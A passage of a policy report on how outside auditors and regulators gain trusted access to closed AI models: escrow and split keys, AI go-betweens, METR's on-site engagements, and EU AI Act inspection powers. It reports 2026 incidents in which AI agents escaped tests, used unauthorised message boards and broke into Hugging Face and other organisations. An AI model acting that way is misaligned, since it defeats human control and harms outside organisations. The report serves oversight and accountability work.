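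The people and companies in the data have to trust the agency to keep their records secret and to check results competently. The researchers have to trust it to supply accurate data. They usually don't mind if staff read their code, but an auditor with secret prompts would object to staff reading them.

The agency has a strong reason to protect data because its main work depends on public cooperation. A serious leak would make people less willing to answer its surveys, so the agency would lose much more from a leak than it could gain. It may also be able to compare a company's answers with tax records, and the law can penalise false answers. A data centre that hosted AI models could draw on the staff's experience of output control but would have none of these ways to check what a developer had supplied. It would also need far more computing power, and protection against foreign intelligence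 agencies as well as careless academics.

### How Social Science One went wrong

Social Science One shows the risk of relying on an intermediary that cannot check what a company gives it. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded it in 2018 to give academics safe access to Facebook's data on how people share links. Shortly before, news had broken that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. A commission of senior academics would see confidential information about the company and choose research topics, and its members would give up the right to publish what they saw. Charitable foundations paid for the research, and Facebook could not veto the findings.

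This arrangement did well on most of the tests of neutrality. Facebook did not pay the academics and could not dismiss them from their universities. But Facebook was the only source of the data. Delivery took far longer than expected, partly because of disputes over privacy, and in 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw. In February 2020 Facebook released a large dataset covering about 38 million links, with noise added to protect users.

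In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the American figures left out about half of its US users. The data covered only people whose political leanings Facebook could infer from their activity, although the company had told researchers it covered everyone. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. By then researchers had been using the data for a year and a half. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had found the mistake by comparing the dataset with a report Facebook had published for another purpose.

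The academics' independence did not help them notice the gap, because they could not see the original records. Attestation would not have helped either. An enclave could have shown that the researchers' code ran on exactly the file Facebook supplied, but the file would still have been incomplete. The study of Dailymotion had the same weakness. Its finding that the site's algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos depended on Dailymotion having loaded complete data. There is no sign that data was missing, but OpenMined could not have confirmed that it was complete.

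Giglietto needed a second source that Facebook had not prepared for the researchers. For an AI auditor, the closest equivalent is the version of the model sold to the public, which cannot be used for checks before release.

### Escrow and split keys

If no single host is trustworthy enough, the parties can divide control among several. In escrow, someone deposits an item with a third party, who hands it over only under agreed conditions. For example, a software supplier may deposit its source code with an escrow company, which gives the code to a customer if the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI developer could similarly deposit an encrypted copy of its weights before an audit, which would stop it from changing the model halfway through or withdrawing it after a bad result.

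Somebody still has to hold the decryption key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key into shares so that, for example, any two of three holders can rebuild it but one alone learns nothing about it. The two-of-three case works because two points determine a straight line.

Suppose that the key is 42, though real keys are far longer. The developer picks a random slope, here 30, and uses the line

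*y* = 42 + 30*x* (mod 97)

where "mod 97" means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. It then gives out three points on the line:

- The developer keeps the point at *x* = 1, where *y* = 72.
- The host gets the point at *x* = 2, where *y* = 102 − 97 = 5.
- An escrow company gets the point at *x* = 3, where *y* = 132 − 97 = 35.

The host also stores the encrypted weights. If the developer refuses to continue, the host and the escrow company can combine their points to recover the key. The slope is 35 − 5 = 30. Going back two steps from the host's point gives 5 − 60 = −55, and adding 97 gives the key, 42. The host cannot recover the key alone. For each possible key from 0 to 96, exactly one slope would produce the host's point, so the host learns nothing about the key from its point.

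The number of shares required affects the risk of both theft and loss. The table illustrates this with an assumed 5% chance that each holder, independently of the others, lets a thief copy its share, and a separate 5% chance that it loses the share or refuses to use it.

| Shares needed | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the holders cannot open the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| One holder has the whole key | 5% | 5% |
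| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring all three shares protects best against theft but gives every holder a veto, including a developer who dislikes the results. Requiring two of three is a reasonable compromise if the holders are independent. It is much weaker if one government can give orders to both the host and the escrow company, or if both keep their shares with the same cloud provider.

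Splitting the key protects the weights only in storage. To run the model, some machine has to rebuild the key and decrypt the weights, and whoever controls that machine could copy both. The holders could send their shares only to an enclave whose attestation each had checked, but the arrangement would then have the weaknesses of enclaves. Or their representatives could combine the shares on an isolated machine in a locked room and stay until someone had wiped its memory. That would suit a short audit better than one lasting months.

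Escrow also doesn't show that the developer deposited the right model. Software escrow companies face the same problem, and some will build the deposited code and test whether it works for an extra fee. A host could run the deposited weights and compare the outputs with the product's, but again only after the release.

### An AI model as the go-between

A human intermediary can't forget what they have read, and an inspector who examines one developer's training methods may later work for another. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using an AI model in a sealed environment as the intermediary instead. The two sides would agree on the model, its instructions, what each side may put in and what may come out. The model would process both sides' secrets, return its answer and retain no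 data.

Shumailov and colleagues, who work at Google, give the example of a regulator checking whether a company stores users' private data safely. A go-between model reads the company's code and can answer only "YES" or "NO". In the running example, such a model could read the developer's training records and report whether the version submitted for audit had received extra training in caution.

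Secure multi-party computation cannot readily do this, because it needs a precisely defined calculation, and nobody can express the question of whether a record shows extra training in caution as a short list of additions and multiplications. An ordinary program in an enclave has the same difficulty. An AI model can judge untidy documents, but its users have to trust its judgement as well as the machine it runs on. They also need assurance that it keeps no memory between uses and that information can leave only by the agreed route. Shumailov and colleagues accept that these guarantees are weaker than a mathematical proof.

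When they wrote, there was serious doubt about whether models were competent enough for this role. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to check 1,000 attempts to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time. Models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence about current ones.

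Deliberate deception is harder to handle. If the intermediary is an open model, a dishonest developer can practise on its own copy until it finds wording for its records that produces the answer it wants. If the model is closed, the two sides cannot inspect it fully, and one may suspect the model's maker has trained it to favour the other. They could use five models from different makers and accept the majority's answer, so a cheat would have to fool or corrupt at least three. But the same misleading document might fool several models at once.

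Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version and found that a model in an enclave could still disclose private inputs in its answers. They trained the model to resist repeating sensitive details and added a monitor to rewrite answers that paraphrased them. This lowered the model's performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points. They assume that the chip maker is honest and exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use.

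A strict yes-or-no answer limits leaks much more tightly. One answer a week can reveal at most 52 bits a year, far too little to copy a model. But it gives no reasons, so a wrong answer is hard to contest. If the intermediary wrongly reports a violation in 1% of weekly checks, and the errors are independent, an innocent developer has about a 41% chance of at least one false accusation in a year. To clear its name, it might have to show a person the records the system was meant to keep private. The two sides could instead agree on a follow-up question for the model to answer inside the enclave, though a guilty developer could use repeated appeals to search for wording that clears it.

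Somebody also has to run the machine. Shumailov and colleagues say there is no established standard for this, and suggest a neutral host that all participants trust, with an enclave to support that trust. They argue that the arrangement still requires less trust than a human go-between, because users depend on limits built into the system instead of a person's discretion. Their argument is persuasive about what happens to the secrets once they are inside the machine.

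It does not control what data the developer supplies. An AI model that reads an incomplete set of training records is in the same position as the academics who received half of Facebook's American data. It would do better if it could query the developer's systems directly and choose which records to see, but someone would have to visit the developer to check that the connection led to the real systems.

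## Access by contract on the developer's premises

An auditor can also work in the developer's offices and inspect its systems there. The weights stay where they are, so nobody has to guard another copy, and the developer can show the auditor records that it would never send out of the building. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but considered it unfeasible at the time. By summer 2026, staff from the non-profit evaluator METR were working inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

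The developer is still the host, however, and the two sides rely mostly on a contract to protect themselves from each other. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually negotiate a separate contract for each engagement, and the public rarely sees the terms. METR is a partial exception because it describes its main terms in its reports.

### What each term protects

The usual terms support the five claims unevenly.

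| Term | What it settles | Claim it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, records, dates and questions the audit covers | The right model ran, if the developer promises in writing which version it will supply | The developer can keep awkward subjects out |
| Confidentiality | What each side must keep secret | The weights did not leak; the tests did not leak, if the duty binds the developer too | Leaks are hard to trace |
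| Time limits | When access begins and ends | The weights did not leak | The auditor has less time to check anything |
| Publication rights | Whether the auditor may publish, and who must approve | The report gives the findings in full | The developer may refuse to grant them |
| Redaction | What the developer may remove from the report | The weights did not leak, since technical details can help a thief | It works against full findings |
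| Security duties | How the auditor stores data and logins | The weights and tests did not leak | The auditor may fail to carry them out |
| Remedies | What happens after a breach | All five, through deterrence | Somebody has to detect the breach |

These terms do little to show that the computation was faithful. An auditor can watch an engineer type the command that loads the model, but the screen would look the same if the command loaded the safer version in the running example. The developer can promise that it has supplied the right version, and the auditor can sue if the promise is false. But the auditor will have lost little money, and the people who relied on the audit are usually not parties to the contract.

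Damages may not help the developer much either. According to its *Updates*, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is less than the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4, a 2023 model, so METR could not compensate a developer for the loss of a leading model. Not giving the auditor the weights protects the developer better than a right to sue.

### METR's terms in three engagements

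METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for the investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried it out at OpenAI's offices.

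The third engagement was at Anthropic, where METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks.

| Term | Frontier Risk Report | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 16 February to 16 March | Six days over three visits, July and August | 12 August to 29 October |
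| Access | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information | About 1,300 records of agents' work, their messages, and conversations with nine researchers | Internal data, a private version of Anthropic's risk report, and about 15 interviews |
| Scope | Risks from agents used inside the companies | Seven agreed questions, for dates that OpenAI set | AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research |
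| Company's control over the text | Could redact or anonymise its information, or leave the project silently | Could redact non-public information | Could redact non-public information |
| What METR told readers about redactions | Only those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions | Whether important ones remained, in wording agreed where possible | Whether Anthropic had used its right, and whether findings depended on what it removed |

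In some earlier arrangements, METR had to submit its evaluation reports to the company for approval. The Frontier Risk Report did not require this approval. The four companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

The right to leave silently was a large concession in return, because it could bias the results. Suppose ten companies join such a project, three have serious problems, and two of those three withdraw. Readers would see eight companies, one with serious problems, and would put the rate at 12.5% instead of 30%. Readers of METR's report cannot know whether a fifth company joined and left. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

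The tightest limit at OpenAI was on the scope of the investigation. Six of the seven questions resembled ones that METR had proposed in July for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

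OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. It gave reasons for both dates, and said it chose the second because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. But by OpenAI's own account, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. An investigator free to set the dates would probably have wanted to cover these earlier and later events too.

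Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only outside investigation of the break-in. They say California's reporting law did not apply because it covers only narrowly defined "critical" incidents. OpenAI could therefore have refused to let any outside investigators in, which is one reason some people want compulsory audits.

In the Anthropic assessment, METR had more time and broader access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

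METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't judge how well METR interpreted the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Another expert with the same evidence might have chosen a different figure.

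Deeper access can make a report harder for outsiders to check, because the auditor's conclusions then depend on material the developer will not release. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. The regulator could then ask whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

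### Checking whether the records were complete

The academics at Social Science One could not tell that Facebook had left about half of its American users out of the data it gave them. The investigators at OpenAI faced a similar risk but had a better way to check what they received.

For the first two visits, METR and Redwood worked with about 285 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could miss agents involved in other ways. METR and Redwood wrote in their draft reports that the transcripts had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set.

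The investigators also had a copy of the message board. They picked 100 messages at random and searched their set of transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If the set had covered only 80% of the activity, about 20 messages would have had no matching transcript. They concluded from this test that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of that activity.

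OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so the test could not rule out deliberate deception. But to hide an agent, OpenAI would have had to remove that agent's transcript and messages, and probably other agents' replies to it. Such cross-checks make records harder to falsify, and an auditor on the premises can ask for the extra data the checks require.

The investigators could not test the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request datasets. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to contradict this.

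The transcripts were also so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. A contract does not easily solve this problem. Using a rival company's model would have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. An open model on an isolated machine would avoid both problems, though it might be less capable.

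### Security duties and their limits

The Royal United Services Institute framework by Hurel and colleagues is one attempt to standardise what an auditor must do to keep a developer's secrets. It rates the severity of seven dangers for each of six types of access, which range from making ordinary queries to accessing the computers that run the model. For each danger, it proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls and assigns them to the developer, the auditor or both.

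The three types of control can address the same danger. To stop access from continuing after an audit, for example, a developer could issue logins that expire automatically (a technical control), have someone check that each login has stopped working (a procedural control), and require the auditor to delete any remaining data (a contractual control). Hurel and colleagues base their controls on established security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and assuming that an attacker will get in.

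Google funded the work, and staff from leading developers took part in the workshops, although Hurel and colleagues say that the views are their own. The seven dangers all concern harm to the model or its owner. None covers a developer who supplies the wrong model or records the auditor's tests. The framework also excludes government regulators and law enforcement. It is therefore most useful for auditors whom a developer has chosen to admit.

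METR's precautions show what such duties involve. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and the use of animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", for unreleased models. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. New staff practise responding to awkward questions, and METR logs slips and near misses. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which means an outside assessor has examined the design of its security controls at one point in time.

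Such a certificate doesn't show that the controls will work. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in the months after it described these precautions. In one, in March, a researcher left a program exposed on a personal cloud server. An attacker got the program to reveal an access key for public models and spent three weeks using up credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its normal work uses so much computing and the developer had given it the credits for free, with no spending limit.

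In May, while attackers were already probing METR's systems, a faulty web service exposed some unpublished data, including sensitive data from models with restricted access. An outside researcher found the fault and reported it. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it, and has since hired a head of security and separated its public services from its internal ones. METR did not have any model weights, so neither incident put them at risk.

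A leak can be much worse when outsiders do have the weights, as Meta found with LLaMA in 2023. Meta gave the model to approved researchers under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. Soon afterwards, someone put the full model, including its weights, on BitTorrent, a network where users copy files directly from each other's computers. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

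The licence gave Meta grounds to demand that websites remove the files, but Meta could not recall copies people had already downloaded. It would also have struggled to prove which approved researcher was responsible, since many had the same files. The leak probably did Meta limited damage, because Meta released the next version of the model publicly a few months later. A developer whose business depends on secret weights could not limit the damage that way.

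### The developer chooses its auditor

An auditor who works by invitation has to consider whether the developer will invite it back. METR acknowledged in both the Frontier Risk Report and the OpenAI investigation that its work depends on good relations with the companies. In the Frontier Risk Report, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to encourage comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

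In the second report, the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports. It deserves credit for disclosing these concerns, but a reader can't tell how much they changed the text, and no contract term required the restraint.

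Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the harshest case against such arrangements. The essay responds to a September 2026 pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, partly on the model of supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

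The embedded team started work the following month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the company's criteria for evaluators, including that they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, adds that the METR team had six members and that Anthropic provided their hardware and workspace. Providing these is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it also makes the team dependent on Anthropic for its daily work. An auditor with secret tests would be unwise to keep them on a laptop that the developer manages.

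Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and talking to other organisations. Several evaluators working with the same developer could check each other's conclusions, but the developer could also replace any one of them more easily.

Auditors on the premises also depend on employees to speak frankly to them. If a developer dismisses an engineer who told an auditor about a problem with a model, the developer might say the engineer broke its secrecy rules, while the engineer might say the real offence was criticising the company. Outsiders would have difficulty telling who was right.

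A developer is entitled to punish employees who disclose secrets without permission, even to an auditor. But a punishment may make other employees more cautious, whatever the real reason for it, and an auditor cannot easily measure what they leave out. A contract could reduce the uncertainty by listing the subjects that staff may discuss with the auditor and forbidding the developer to punish them for doing so.

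### Making invited auditors more independent

One reply to these objections is to publish the terms of each engagement. OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and general terms of its investigation, and METR's reports now open with a statement about redactions. This is a small burden on a developer and lets readers decide how much weight to give the findings. Brundage and colleagues would also standardise the terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

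In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the METR employees who investigated OpenAI, argues in a personal capacity that publishing terms is not enough. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with accepted standards, but an AI auditor often has to rely on personal judgement. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers cannot use it to challenge that judgement or develop better standards. Anthropic's redactions six weeks later removed the kind of evidence that Cotra argues should be public.

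Another reply is that an auditor can protect its editorial independence, and METR's dealings with Anthropic offer some support for this. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review judging that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. The review criticised, among other things, the sample size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Five months later, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR more access.

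In November METR disagreed with Anthropic again. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds by July. So METR's criticism has not ended its work with Anthropic. But METR also agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The relationship would face a harder test if METR concluded that Anthropic should not release a valuable model.

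An outside assessor can avoid depending on a developer for money more easily than for access. METR is funded by donations and does not take payment from companies for its assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. It used about $400,000 worth of credits during the OpenAI investigation, about 0.6% of the $71 million in commitments. METR could afford to lose free credits, but it could not have done the work without OpenAI's records.

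A pooled fund could pay auditors who lack generous donors. All the large developers would contribute to it, and a separate body would use the money to hire the auditors. This would be one of the alternative payment models that Brundage and colleagues want developers and auditors to explore. A developer could no longer stop paying an auditor who criticised it, and if the fund also assigned auditors to developers, the developer could not choose a friendly one. The developer could still refuse to let the assigned auditor in, unless the law or a prior agreement required it to accept the fund's choice.

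## Legal powers to inspect

A law can take away a developer's right to refuse an inspection. It can also punish false answers, protect the secrets that an inspection uncovers, and put duties on the inspector that neither side can waive by agreement. A public authority that can fine a developer does not have to show that it lost money, unlike an auditor suing over a broken contract.

Some authorities can also inspect without warning. The European Commission, the EU's executive, used a law on foreign subsidies to carry out an unannounced inspection of Temu, an online marketplace, in Ireland between 2 and 5 December 2025. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that Temu failed to hand over several documents about its management, IT systems and business records, and so may have obstructed the investigation. A similar power would be valuable in an AI audit because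 a developer with no notice would have little time to prepare a substitute model or tidy its records.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and serve as the basis for many products. It puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. These developers have had to assess and reduce those risks since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026.

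The European Commission's AI Office does most of the supervising. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, published by the Commission, describes technical talks with developers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

The mildest formal power is a request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a developer for the documents the Act already requires it to keep, and for anything else needed to judge whether the developer is complying (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024).

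The power to evaluate a model goes further. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may use it when the information it has received is not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can prompt such an investigation. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may then request access to the model, including its source code, and may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The request must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

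So the developer has to give inspectors access, but it knows in advance when they are coming and what they want to see. Neither article provides for a surprise visit like the one Temu received.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, refusing access, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the developer was only negligent. In the running example, the Commission could therefore fine the company if an engineer connected the wrong version by accident, so an honest developer has a reason to check. The Commission can also restrict sales of a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

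### What inspectors may see

Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills in the details, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* it came into force on 10 August 2026. Access may include:

- the model through an API
- its source code
- its weights
- the infrastructure that hosts it
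- the means to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees

This is white-box access, and on paper it goes beyond any access METR has described getting by invitation. The Commission must specify the technical means and conditions in each case. It may also set minimum speeds, so that a developer can't nominally comply by providing an interface too slow to use. The regulation doesn't specify whether access to the weights includes receiving a copy. If the Commission did receive one, it would become another host that thieves could target.

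Under the regulation, the Commission may also require a developer to switch off any logging that could record what the inspectors do, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. This addresses the auditor's complaint that testing on the developer's machines exposes the questions. However, the developer still runs the machines and could leave a hidden log in place. Inspectors with access to the hosting systems could look for one, but they would struggle to prove that none existed.

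An evaluation that leads the Commission to propose a fine could later expose the tests. The Commission must then give the developer a chance to respond, and a limited number of the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts may see the documents in the file without redactions, but may not show them to the developer. The Commission can withhold its own internal documents and, in exceptional circumstances, others too. It is less clear whether it could withhold an outside expert's test questions, so an expert with a valuable private test set would want to settle this before starting.

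### Who may inspect, and who decides what stays secret

When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts they have had with any developer, including the one under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. That is probably a good thing, because the people with the most experience of testing closed models, such as METR's staff, gained it through agreements with developers.

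The experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential. They also come under Article 339 of the EU's main treaty, which binds officials to professional secrecy even after they leave their posts. The Commission must assess experts' security protocols before appointing them, but the regulation sets no minimum standard for these protocols. A developer may object that an expert is not independent or qualified, and the Commission decides whether the objection justifies ending the appointment.

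Proceedings under the AI Act differ most from METR's contracts in how they treat business secrets. The contracts left redactions to the companies, whereas the Commission can make a developer justify each claim of secrecy, supply a version with the secrets blacked out, and briefly describe what each redaction covers. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if an overriding interest justifies it, after giving the owner a week to object. The Commission therefore has the final say over what stays hidden, although it may have its own reasons to keep information secret.

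In an emergency, the Commission can act on preliminary evidence of a breach before a case ends. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market.

### How far the Commission has gone

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The compliance news service GRIP reported in *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* that the requests went to more than 30 companies.

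The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic concern incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from tests and broke into outside organisations. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

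The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. Because the question covers every case, the Commission can check the answers against any escape that comes to light later. A company that left one out will have given an incomplete answer, which is punishable in itself.

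Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. There is no public sign that it has yet demanded access to any closed model's internals or weights.

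The cases may also show how early in a model's life the Act applies. The Act exempts research, and several lawyers told reporters that this puts testing before release outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. This matters for the running example, where the auditor wants to examine an unreleased model. Two rules suggest that the Commission expects to have some authority before release. Developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and its interim measures can keep a model off the market. But a duty to notify is much narrower than a duty to let inspectors read activations, and a court may have to decide how early the Act applies.

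The AI Office also has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Pour Demain, the think tank behind one of the enclave designs, judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The think tank recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

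### What "appropriate" access means

Evaluators appointed by the developer, not Commission inspectors, will do most outside testing under the AI Act. The rules for these evaluators are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Beers and Toner work, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Most developers of the leading models have signed it.

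Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, but the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions. A developer is exempt if it can show either that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. More developers could use the second exception if strict standards leave few qualified evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the AI Office has been developing a scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence, which it discussed with 19 organisations in July 2026.

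The Code says evaluators should have "appropriate" access. Its glossary, which the Future of Life Institute publishes online, defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. It defines best practice as whatever developers of models with systemic risk accept as best. Developers who agree among themselves to give evaluators little access could therefore claim to follow best practice. The glossary is far more exact about attackers, describing a group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, which is close to RAND's third security level.

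Charnock and colleagues tried to make the word more definite by matching a level of access to each of the three standards.

| Standard in the Code | Proposed access to the model | Proposed information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| State of the art | Grey-box | Substantial | A large gain in capability |
| More innovative | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

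This is a reasonable reading, but the Code doesn't require it. A developer could argue that black-box access is appropriate for nearly everything.

During the drafting, some companies or their representatives wanted to keep that flexibility. One comment in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, asked for more flexible methods instead of an emphasis on white-box or grey-box access. Another, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, objected that "non-restrictive" access for evaluators went far beyond existing practice. The final wording can accommodate both objections, though this does not prove that the comments changed it.

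The Code is more helpful about which model the evaluators should see. In risk assessment, "model" normally covers every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A developer that showed evaluators only the safer version in the running example would break this commitment, but the evaluators would still have to find out that it had done so.

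The AI Office has not decided what access evaluators should have when they work inside a company for a long period, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on the subject in January 2027. The questions include how long such evaluators should stay, what they may publish, on what grounds a developer may redact their reports, and who should resolve disputes about scope. METR has had to negotiate these terms for itself.

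### American and British measures

American states have mostly required disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days, and say to what extent outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

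These laws make a developer's public statements more reliable, because a false one can lead to a fine. They don't give an outside auditor a right to test the model. The duty to report incidents is also narrow, and California's did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The requirement will create regular work for auditors and make it harder for developers to avoid them altogether. The audits' value as a check on closed models will depend on whether auditors examine the models themselves or mainly the company's documents and procedures.

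The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the most direct proposal in Congress for access to weights. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. A developer that deployed a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department has more experience than most agencies of guarding secrets because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, but the bill would create the extra copies that RAND advises against.

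Other federal proposals would license evaluators. Licensing could keep out incompetent evaluators and discourage the others from softening reports, since they could lose their licences. It would also let the government exclude an evaluator it disliked. Congress had passed neither kind of bill by early December 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

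| Place | What the law provides | Position in early December 2026 |
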